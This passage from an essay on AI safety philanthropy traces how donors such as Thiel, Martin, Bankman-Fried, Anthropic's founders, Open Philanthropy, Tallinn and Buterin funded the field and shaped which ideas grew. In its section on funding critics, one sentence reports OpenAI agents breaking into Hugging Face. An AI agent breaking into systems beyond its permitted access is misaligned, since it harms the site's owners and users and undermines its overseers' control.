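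Thiel's investment in DeepMind doesn't by itself rule out that he feared AI, since Tallinn also invested in it while funding SIAI. But Tallinn had written down his fear before he gave to SIAI, and he went on to fund many other groups that worked on the danger. Thiel did neither. By autumn 2025 he was openly hostile to such worries. In a series of lectures in San Francisco, he described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

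He may have been persuaded and later changed his mind. He was still giving in 2010, when SIAI added humanity's chances of surviving new technology to its stated purpose, and in 2013, when it replaced most of its public outreach with mathematical research on safe AI. If he had only wanted somebody to build AI, he had little reason to keep funding that work. His lectures don't settle whether he was persuaded, because a person can hate the idea of stopping AI and still think AI is dangerous.

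Still, the reply requires a donor who gave because they already believed in the danger, and Thiel's record doesn't show that he was one. He was probably persuaded that superhuman AI was possible and enormously important, and perhaps that somebody ought to think about making it safe. He may have supported Yudkowsky mainly because he found him unusually interesting and because Yudkowsky took the subject seriously when few others did. I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines can excite readers as easily as frighten them, and it had excited Yudkowsky himself for years.

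Thiel was also SIAI's lead donor while Yudkowsky was writing many of the posts that Tallinn read. So Tallinn, who fits the reply best, was persuaded partly by writing that Thiel, who fits it badly, had helped to fund. It would be hard for a critic to call this a plot, since Thiel seems to have had no wish to spread alarm. Still, some of the money came first and supported Yudkowsky while he wrote, so a defender can't claim that money only followed the ideas.

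### James Martin and a small part of £70 million

James Martin, who made his fortune in information technology, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, at the time the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for Nick Bostrom to start the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how this came about.

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford. He had already come across Martin, who produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research about the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped the plans could include his own subjects and made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI's staff used to tell a more dramatic version, in which the university seated the two men together at a dinner,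 Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin was "blown away".

That story is second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Bostrom's conversation could well have impressed Martin, since colleagues say he is at his most charming when explaining why a question is the most important in the universe. But Martin already intended to fund this general kind of research before Bostrom approached the university, so the conversation can't have given him the idea. It probably got Bostrom a share of money that Oxford would have received anyway.

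Martin was seriously interested in the century's dangers. He published a book about them the year after the gift, so he had almost certainly begun thinking about them before he gave the money. Of the three early donors, he comes closest to the order the reply describes. But his conviction was that humanity's future deserved study, and nothing in the story of the gift suggests that AI stood out for him among the dangers.

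FHI didn't put AI first either. The grant paid for a few people for three years. They worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, including a project on improving human thinking that the European Union helped to fund. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg also studied what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. The institute's first large work on catastrophe was a 2008 collection of essays on many threats, among them asteroids, nuclear war and totalitarian government.

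Bostrom and his staff began to spend much more of their time on the risks of AI only in the early 2010s, when AI research was making quick progress again. He was writing a book about catastrophes in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*. Martin had paid for a place where people could follow their curiosity, and his first grant had probably run out several years before they turned more of their attention to AI.

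### Persuaded of what, and by whom

Brian Atkins came to his views in a community where he and Yudkowsky had been arguing for years. He believed superhuman AI was coming and the right people should build it. Yudkowsky presumably did much to persuade Thiel that the subject mattered, but the danger may never have been what attracted Thiel. Martin thought about the century's risks on his own and needed Bostrom only to show him who might study them. None of the three seems to have given money because he thought AI might kill everyone and wanted somebody to prevent it.

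The reply can't explain the first gifts, but those gifts are at least as big a problem for the invention claim. A donor who has no particular fear of AI, or who wants it sooner, has no reason to pay people to frighten the public about it. Critics would have a stronger argument if they said that the first donors kept two unusual thinkers in full-time work and that the worry grew as a result.

Even that argument has limits, because both men had begun their work without the money. Bostrom was writing about existential risks, including the risk from machine intelligence, by 2001, four years before Martin's gift, and the two exchanged ideas on the Extropians' list, which was free to join. The early donors paid for time. The Atkinses' $32,000 a year and Martin's three years of salaries for a handful of people were tiny beside Musk's $10 million, but they may have mattered more, because in 2000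 or 2005 there was hardly anyone else to ask. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that big foundations were run by committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other", and said his best hope was one rich person who could decide quickly.

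## Donors who held the belief before they had the money

The donors described so far had a fortune or a business before anyone persuaded them to care about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of Anthropic took up their ideals as students or young researchers and became rich later, partly because of what they believed.

### Bankman-Fried chooses finance

In 2012 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, was visiting American universities to talk about careers that do good. In Swell AI's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, a podcast transcript, he recalls having lunch with Bankman-Fried. He thinks Bankman-Fried had already been active on an online forum about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bankman-Fried was considering several careers, including politics and "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate the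 income.

MacAskill's pitch was about poverty. He reckoned that saving a life in a poor country cost about $2,000, according to a profile by the investment firm Sequoia Capital quoted in the blog post *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022). At that rate, a million dollars could save 500 people, and a billion could save half a million. After studying physics at MIT, Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street. In 2016 he pledged to give at least 10 percent of his income to effective charities, and in 2019 he founded FTX.

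In early 2022 he told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill had been promoting when they met, that a second billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who spends it on himself but can help as many strangers as the first. He reasoned that a person who plans to give the money away should therefore take bigger risks than one who plans to keep it. He started FTX even though he thought it had only a 20 percent chance of success.

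Sam Bankman-Fried probably did go into finance in order to give. His fraud conviction makes his own account less credible, but the 2016 pledge is consistent with that account and dates from before FTX.

It is much less clear when he began to worry about AI. In the same interview he said that he had given away $50 million to $100 million, and that lobbying Congress and some states to prepare for pandemics was probably the largest item. Asked which grants he was proud of, he named that work and some projects on democratic reform. He had recently hired Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI and Open Philanthropy, to run his new foundation, which aimed to give more than $100 million that year. Its grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy alone. Fortune (2022) attributed the fund's focus on AI safety to EA's priorities, and noted that the fund's chief executive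 and advisers were all prominent in the movement.

Before Bankman-Fried had money, he believed he should earn as much as he could and give it where it did the most good. He seems to have come to AI later, through people who applied that principle for him, much as Karnofsky did for Moskovitz and Tuna. He fits the reply well as a donor to good causes in general, but nothing in this record shows that he feared AI before he was rich.

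### Anthropic's founders

Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, recalls sharing a car with his fellow founder Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, and talking about how to work out where donations help most. He joked that as students they had "so much largesse" to hand out. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, takes the story from a talk Kaplan gave in April 2025. By then the two men had a fortune to give away, so Kaplan had reason to remember the conversation fondly. He also doesn't mention AI in the story.

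There is better evidence that some of them were thinking about AI risk early. In 2011 Amodei doubted that SIAI's ideas would apply to real systems, but in October 2013 he was debating AI strategy with Yudkowsky. Fortune reported that he and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in late 2020, partly over safety. Ben Mann, who helped start Anthropic but isn't one of the seven founders named in its share filing, wrote a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

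The AI news publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, lists Mann's post among several ties to EA in its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dario Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed the same 10 percent pledge as Bankman-Fried. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from EA, but nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

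People also move to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of AI safety. Karnofsky did, and so did Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he will help design the character of Claude, the company's AI.

### Money given, pledged and projected

In January 2026 Dario Amodei disclosed that all seven Anthropic founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In October the company set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and committed 5 percent of its shares to it. It has also promised to match shares that employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. About half the staff take part.

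Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on November 18 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the fullest account of what this means for charity. Most of the money is still in shares, and almost none of it has reached a charity.

| Money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First grants to Bay Area charities | $500,000 | Given |
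| Gifts to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards | $40 million | Given during 2026 |
| Company commitments to Bay Area nonprofits, research on AI and jobs, and a fellowship at nonprofits | $400 million in total | Committed |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Shares held by a company that Anthropic owns, with no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
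| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Founders' 80 percent | About $112 billion | Pledged, not binding |

The last four amounts total roughly $260 billion, at share prices between $83 and $95. If Anthropic's value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion, as Nolan reported, the founders' pledge is now worth about $75 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. In its filing, Anthropic called the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

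The price of the shares also explains why reports of the pledge differ so much. In January, the estimates of the founders' wealth in Fortune (2026) implied a pledge of about $21 billion. By March Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, and by November it had reached $112 billion, although nobody had promised a larger fraction. The Bull Moose Project reported that donors around Coefficient had publicly pledged $37.8 billion, which is probably the same estimate.

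Projections for the whole industry are even rougher. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects about $40 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger's figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

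Much of this money may never go to AI safety. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders pledged money to "philanthropic causes", and that Amodei's reason was the danger of a "level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) gives help for workers as an example of what the company's fund might do. Charities working on poverty and wild animals are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Still, one percent of TechCrunch's $156 billion total, which leaves out the founders, would be about four times the AI safety funding in Coefficient's public lists for 2025.

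### Why this is the best case for the reply

A critic can ask what Tallinn and Musk, who were already rich, wanted from the cause. That question is harder to ask about Amodei in 2013, when he had no AI company to protect. Worry about AI influenced where he and his colleagues worked and why they left OpenAI. The company they then founded made them rich, and they have promised to give most of the wealth away. If some of it goes to AI safety, the ideas will have had more influence than the reply claims. Tallinn's reading only redirected a fortune he had already made from internet telephony, but Anthropic's founders might not have made theirs if they had thought AI harmless. They might still have become rich by staying at OpenAI, but the pledges and the unusually generous match would have been less likely.

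Earlier donors helped at several points, though. Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders worked, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round. The founders needed other people's money before their ideas could earn any, and some of that money came from donors who shared their worry about AI.

The evidence also covers only a few people. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, many of whom joined when the company was already very valuable. Some may have joined because they feared AI, some for the salary or because the work interested them, and some may have learned to fear AI from their colleagues. One can't assume that all of them held the belief before they had the money.

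### The fortune now depends on the company

Amodei and his colleagues now own shares in an AI company, and a financial stake can affect which beliefs a person keeps as well as which he adopts. Karnofsky could change his mind about AI in 2014 without losing much himself. If Anthropic's founders concluded today that nobody should build more powerful models, acting on that conclusion could destroy most of their wealth, and with it most of the money they have promised to charity.

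Anthropic's founders became rich because they not only feared AI but also believed that worried people should build advanced AI themselves, which was roughly Brian Atkins's position in 2000. They had already acted on that belief at OpenAI, so it, like their fear, came before their Anthropic shares. People who shared their fear but thought nobody should build such systems had no reason to join the company, and got no shares. The wealth has therefore gone to one side of a dispute among people who all believed that AI was dangerous.

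The income of Anthropic's founders now depends on recursive self-improvement, one of the ideas that first frightened Tallinn and one they have warned about themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the company's share filing in detail, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is the company's core plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thought the filing played down the danger to investors and mentioned existential risk only briefly. This is weak evidence of what the founders privately believe, because a company selling shares has obvious reasons to sound normal.

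Giving the shares away would reduce the conflict but not remove it. At the listing price the founders would keep about $28 billion between them, and Sataua notes that each could give away up to 98 percent of their shares and still help to control the company. The charities, and anyone else who hopes for a grant, would also have a reason to want the share price to rise, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for every 50 percent rise in its value.

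The conflict is sharpest for groups that check whether AI companies are safe. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, wrote that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit might own no shares and still risk losing major donations by publishing a harsh report. Karnofsky also favours measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down, which may be the most practical approach but is also the one that costs Anthropic's shareholders least.

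### Safeguards

Some nonprofits limit whose money they take. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told the publication Transformer that it refuses gifts from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As stated, that policy would not exclude an ordinary engineer at Anthropic, though METR said it usually applied tighter limits and had turned down donations. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no personal donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large labs. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from employees of those labs.

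Donors can also distance themselves from the money. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson Pollard cites. Anthropic has promised not to use its fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts, though it makes political gifts from other money. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of EA, expects employees to mostly keep their pledges, but he doubts that paying people to hold you accountable can work well without rules that bind the whole industry.

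Coefficient has asked more funders to join it in AI safety, partly to "correct our blind spots". Anthropic's employees could do that if they chose their own grants. But Coefficient also runs pooled funds for donors who can give at least $250,000 a year, and employees who give through one leave the choice of grants to Coefficient's advisers.

### Do these donors pay their own critics?

Defenders can answer that donors with AI money pay for criticism of the industry, including their own companies. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is real scrutiny of a leading AI company, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and chose its own investigators. A grant that led to an equally close look at Anthropic would be better evidence.

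Transformer, a smaller but closer example, gets most of its funding from Coefficient, but it published an article on how Anthropic money might compromise the groups that oversee Anthropic. The article also criticised Coefficient's influence. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn also funded MIRI, which thinks the technology Anthropic is building would kill everyone. So donors with a stake in Anthropic have sometimes funded people who disagree with it.

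PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has not received funding from Coefficient. Its director, Holly Elmore, accuses Coefficient of refusing "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might simply think the group ineffective. But Transformer expects little of the money from Anthropic shares to reach PauseAI or MIRI either.

Anthropic's political giving is harder to classify. By March, the company had given Public First Action $20 million, and its employees had given $401,250 to four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom AI safety supporters regard as champions of their cause. The kind of rules these politicians support would also bind Anthropic, so the gifts aren't simply self-serving. But they support regulation that the company has decided it can accept. Deborah Raji objected in 2023 that strict rules may suit the companies best able to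 afford them, and her objection applies here too.

We can't tell from any of these grants whether Anthropic's founders and staff will use their own fortunes to fund opposition to the company. Employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that opened in February, so some have probably already given money away, but the founders have not decided who will receive their gifts. Much of the staff's money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that have no yearly minimum for giving and can keep a donor's name from the recipient. Anonymity might protect a reviewer from pressure, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether these donors were funding their critics.

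## How persuaded donors choose which ideas grow

The selection claim is that donors decided which ideas, groups and methods in AI safety grew. It can be true even if everyone involved is sincere, because a donor who honestly fears AI still has to decide whom to pay. Donors can affect the field by giving some causes a first grant and refusing others, and by dividing money unevenly among rival groups. Researchers may adjust their work to what they expect donors to like, and a donor who leaves can strand people who depended on the money. Some of these effects change only what work people can afford to do. Others may change what people believe, which is a bigger problem for the reply that donors were persuaded before they gave, because the ideas would then be an effect of the money.

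### One funder's share

Donors have more power to choose which ideas grow when rejected researchers have few others to ask, as in AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates what eleven funders gave to the field in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
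| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72 percent | 56 percent |

These are rough estimates, and they count some money twice. The table leaves out FLI, many individual donors, and safety spending by AI companies and governments. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it has made public, so its actual share in 2025 may have been higher. Its $1 billion for 2026 looks too high, because that is about all that remains of its expected giving after global health, and it also has to fund work on farm animals and pandemics. Still, Coefficient probably supplied well over half of the outside money in 2025, and its share seems to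 be falling as new donors arrive.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated" share of AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures turns down some work its advisers like. Some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving is looking for new clients, so it has a reason to make such opportunities sound attractive, but it is also admitting that its main client's preferences leave good work unfunded.

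Smaller donors' influence is somewhat larger than their share of the funding. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

Donors' preferences also matter more in this field because results rarely correct them, whereas a funder of malaria nets can count deaths. As Campos and Schiff point out, nobody can easily observe whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely, so grantmakers have to rely on indirect signs, which they choose based on what they already think about AI.

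### Who gets a first grant

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, after the couple's adviser changed his mind about AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it first focused on building institutions and training people. Those grants helped determine which experts were available for later funders and governments to hire.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it no longer planned, by default, to take on new causes in the near term. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, gave the more recent subject of digital minds as an example of what this excluded. Work on digital minds asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, and Berger invited other donors to get in touch.

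Moskovitz explained himself at length in the comments under Berger's post. He wrote that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in *The Terminator*, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later withdrew the remark because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said he counted digital minds "within the circle of moral concern" and, though he kept the subject off his own list, hoped another donor would pay for the research and help explain it to the public.

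Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought this was a serious mistake. He argued that people who intend to control artificial minds should ask whether those minds matter, and that the answer could affect technical decisions about how to control them.

In October 2025 Berger's organisation reported that Good Ventures, after refusing for about fifteen months, was now open to supporting work on whether AI systems could matter morally. By mid-2026 Longview had a fund for it. The refusal affected who could afford to work on the question and how soon, but nothing suggests that it changed anyone's opinion, since the staff who wanted to explore the question still wanted to.

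### Rival approaches: the MIRI grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire about five more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year. MIRI was mostly working on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would think. One problem was how such a reasoner should bet on a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to prove.

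Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review a few recent results that MIRI had picked. Most reviewers found the work hard but unremarkable, though one paper impressed its reviewer. The advisers thought a bright student working alone could have produced about as much in one to three years. They also doubted that the theory would be useful if deep learning led to extremely powerful AI within two decades.

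The advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which all four helped write that same summer, proposed studying safety in the kinds of machine-learning systems that already existed. So the people judging MIRI had a competing research programme. This doesn't make them wrong, and hardly anyone else was qualified. Christiano, who had worked on these questions longest, thought best of MIRI. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which supports the advisers' doubts. But a donor with the same fear of AI could have hired different advisers and backed MIRI's programme instead.

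Campos and Schiff describe a wider shift away from MIRI's views in 2015 and 2016. MIRI expected AI to improve very suddenly and thought making it safe was extremely hard. The newer group, led by Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, expected more gradual progress and wanted to experiment on real systems, often inside AI companies. Open Philanthropy had granted the field $330 million by 2023, and Campos and Schiff think this money let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways. The newer group might have prevailed without the grants, because AI companies were hiring and their systems gave researchers something to test, but the grants probably made the shift faster and more complete.

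MIRI continued to attract funding. MIRI (2016) called the award its largest grant so far and still planned to double its research team, with help from other donors. A year later, an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very favourable review of one of MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although most of the advice Open Philanthropy had received still left it sceptical. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million in 2019 on a committee's recommendation, and another $7.7 million followed in 2020. But Open Philanthropy was not persuaded of the general approach. By the end of 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, it considered most work on agent foundations not good enough to fund.

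The 2016 decision seems to have changed how many people MIRI could hire but not what its researchers thought. It may have influenced what outsiders thought, though. Open Philanthropy had kept the first grant small partly because it feared that a large one would look like a strong endorsement, so it evidently expected other people to treat its grants as evidence about which research was good. If they did, a grant's size could change their beliefs as well as MIRI's budget.

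### Research or advocacy

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, stopped operating in 2025 after the main funders declined to fund it. Its director then published a long critique of how they choose what to fund. He estimated that American AI policy had about three researchers for every political advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed because good proposals were going unused with no one to promote them.

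He blamed the people who made the grants. By his count, the funders' teams had about four people with an academic style of work for every one with a background in political advocacy. He thought the academic staff would understand research better than lobbying and were more likely to have friends who did research. He also looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside EA. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homeless services, where judges scored applications against published criteria, but the rejection letters he now received contained no scores.

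The funders gave him several answers:

- Open Philanthropy praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and its record as a lobbyist. It said that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce, partly because gifts to them get worse tax treatment, and that several other advocacy groups were doing great work.
- Longview said it knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could pay for.
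- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA fund, worried that the Center blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone. He also denied that any well-run fund used formal criteria, and the director replied with examples of funds that do.
- Another grantmaker feared that groups would chase whatever the criteria measured, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

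The director had just lost his own funding, so he was hardly neutral. His ratio doesn't show how many advocates the field needs, and funders can reject one lobbying group without being biased against lobbying. Some of the imbalance has other causes. Todd notes that foundations can't give to political campaigns, and that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to seem influenced by an American funder. A fair test would compare how often equally good research and advocacy projects get funded, but none of the funders seems to have published the figures. Still, the director's explanation is plausible, because people generally find it easier to recognise good work of the kind they have done themselves. The dispute over MIRI raised much the same problem.

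When the money ran out, the Center's staff lost the means to lobby, but they don't seem to have changed their minds about AI. Since advocates work to persuade legislators, a funder that declines to pay for advocacy may indirectly affect what legislators come to believe.

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis found a similar pattern in the history of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In a 2019 study, she argued that the NAACP had put the fight against lynching and mob violence first until it sought money in the 1920s from the Garland Fund, a sympathetic left-wing foundation. The fund's directors had other priorities, and their support helped to move the organisation's main effort towards unequal education. Francis calls this "movement capture". It could happen even if the NAACP's leaders still thought lynching was urgent, because the funding changed what they could pay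 for. The NAACP also had influence over the fund, since its leader, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the fund's board. Francis could see what changed because the NAACP had members and an agenda before the fund arrived. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because much of that field grew up on its donors' money and has no earlier agenda to compare.

### Guessing what donors want

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published a paper criticising the methods of existential risk research and calling for more democratic ones. The published version was their 28th, and more than twenty people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to disagree. Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. Some reviewers had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending donors.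 Senior scholars warned the pair privately that criticising leading figures in EA could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

This is one side's account, and it doesn't identify the people who applied the pressure. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears were justified, and they did not report a threat from any donor. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that he was sorry and offered to help find money for serious criticism of EA.

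But a donor's later kindness can't undo the effect of such fears. Less stubborn authors might have given up at version ten, and no donor would have known. Other people thanked Cremer and Kemp privately but did not want to be named. The fear of losing money changed what these people said, but not what they believed. When members of a field keep their doubts to themselves, the field looks more united than it is, and newcomers may mistake that for evidence that the prevailing view is right. Donors can influence beliefs this way without intending to.

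Moskovitz has conceded something close to this. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka told him that people had become afraid to pursue certain subjects. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he was relying on Habryka's impression of other people's feelings. He said this wasn't his aim and promised to try to reduce it. But he declined to explain particular decisions, because every explanation gave people more to attack. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. This was understandable, given how much argument the announcement had caused, but it probably made the problem worse, because researchers who don't know what a donor objects to may avoid many subjects the donor wouldn't mind.

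Funders also steer researchers openly. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million in early 2025 for work on a list of topics the funder had drawn up with its technical advisers. It invited applications from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Government science agencies do much the same, and a public list at least saves applicants from guessing. But someone who spends two years on a topic because a grant was available may well come to think it important. The money would then have changed what the researcher believed, although the belief might still be correct.

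### When a donor leaves

The 2024 announcement also ended support for some work that Good Ventures was already funding. Good Ventures said the cuts came to less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one area. It described them as "not reflective of the value" of the work and said the decision was its own, not the staff's. It didn't publish a list of the cuts, but commenters on Berger's post compiled one that included work on wild animals and on farmed insects and shrimp. Habryka reported that Lightcone had also become ineligible for funding, and he thought Good Ventures was excluding a whole community more than a set of topics.

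Moskovitz explained that he had less energy, attention and political influence to spare than money, and that he felt answerable for everything he funded. San Franciscans still blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because he had given a grant in 2019 to a group that later backed Boudin, though he said he hadn't even voted for him. He also thought that the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, were too ready to welcome people with fringe opinions. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community "even if it seems to have positive EV", that is, even if the grants seemed to do more good than harm on average.

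He had gone along with his advisers' recommendations "for a really long time", but he now said he didn't sufficiently trust their judgement. When he began making more of the decisions himself, some groups lost their funding although nobody had shown that their work was bad.

A cut that is minor for a donor can remove much of a recipient's funding. In the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...*, someone at the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that grants for invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work for a year and a half. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb's foundation, promised to keep the insect research going through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding. The writer also guessed that the group had lost significant funding for research on AI sentience because of the change.

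Berger called such dependence on one donor "a structural risk". Moskovitz said that he had "apparent power" only in subjects that most donors found strange, and that it came from the lack of other funders rather than from any formal control. He was probably right about the cause, but groups with no other funder still depended on him. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, which could have kept funding such work without him, but his staff told him that the public would still hold him responsible for its choices.

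The withdrawal did not win Habryka's agreement. He told Moskovitz that he thought the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world. He also argued that the withdrawal would put off future donors, because unusual ideas had attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Moskovitz thought the movement's odder parts were driving donors away. Tallinn is one case that supports Habryka, since Tallinn spent most of a year reading essays that many philanthropists would have found bizarre. If Habryka is right in general, donors who stop funding strange ideas also affect which rich people the field persuades next.

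The quarrel looked less final two years later. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Habryka announced a new grantmaking programme called Lightcone Commons in 2026, and its first funders included both Moskovitz and Tallinn.

### Tallinn's several judges

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the power to choose among several people it calls recommenders. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars given to an applicant would be and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. A computer program then simulates the recommenders giving away money in small amounts. Each recommender's next dollar goes to the applicant for whom that recommender values it most, given what the others have already contributed. If a recommender thinks one group badly needs $200,000 but could do little with more, the program gives the group that much and then moves on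 to the recommender's next favourite. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates before the last round, and Tallinn makes the final decision.

In this process, a proposal that one judge loves and five find odd can succeed, because the enthusiast controls a share of the budget. It would usually fail under majority voting, so the process protects unpopular ideas better than a committee would. In 2025 the process recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, most of it for AI.

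But Tallinn still chooses the recommenders and how much money each can direct. He also publishes his priorities, which include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so applicants can guess what he wants. The fund is less than a tenth the size of Coefficient's public giving to AI safety, and it doesn't always provide an independent opinion. When it turned down the Center for AI Policy, one recommender admitted to knowing little about Washington and relying mainly on what people there said. If those people also advise the larger funders, an applicant can receive several rejections based on the same few opinions.

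Habryka said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on the fund and on a related project to bring in more donors. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and took much of the blame for the lack of other funders. He had seen FTX's arrival as a sign that more donors would follow, though he didn't think FTX alone was enough. When FTX collapsed, he became preoccupied with the problem again.

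### Buterin's gift and the turn to the public

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI, with no conditions, Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him about half the total supply unasked. FLI received $665 million from the gift, about twice what Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole field by 2023. Donors usually keep some control because they can refuse to renew a grant, but FLI already has the money, so Buterin would have no more say than any other critic if he objected to how FLI spends it.

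Because he didn't control how the money was spent, FLI's leaders chose what to fund, much as FLI's staff had when Musk gave his $10 million. They could pay for things that Coefficient might consider too risky or too public, without worrying about how Good Ventures would react. Other groups still had to worry about that unless FLI chose to fund them.

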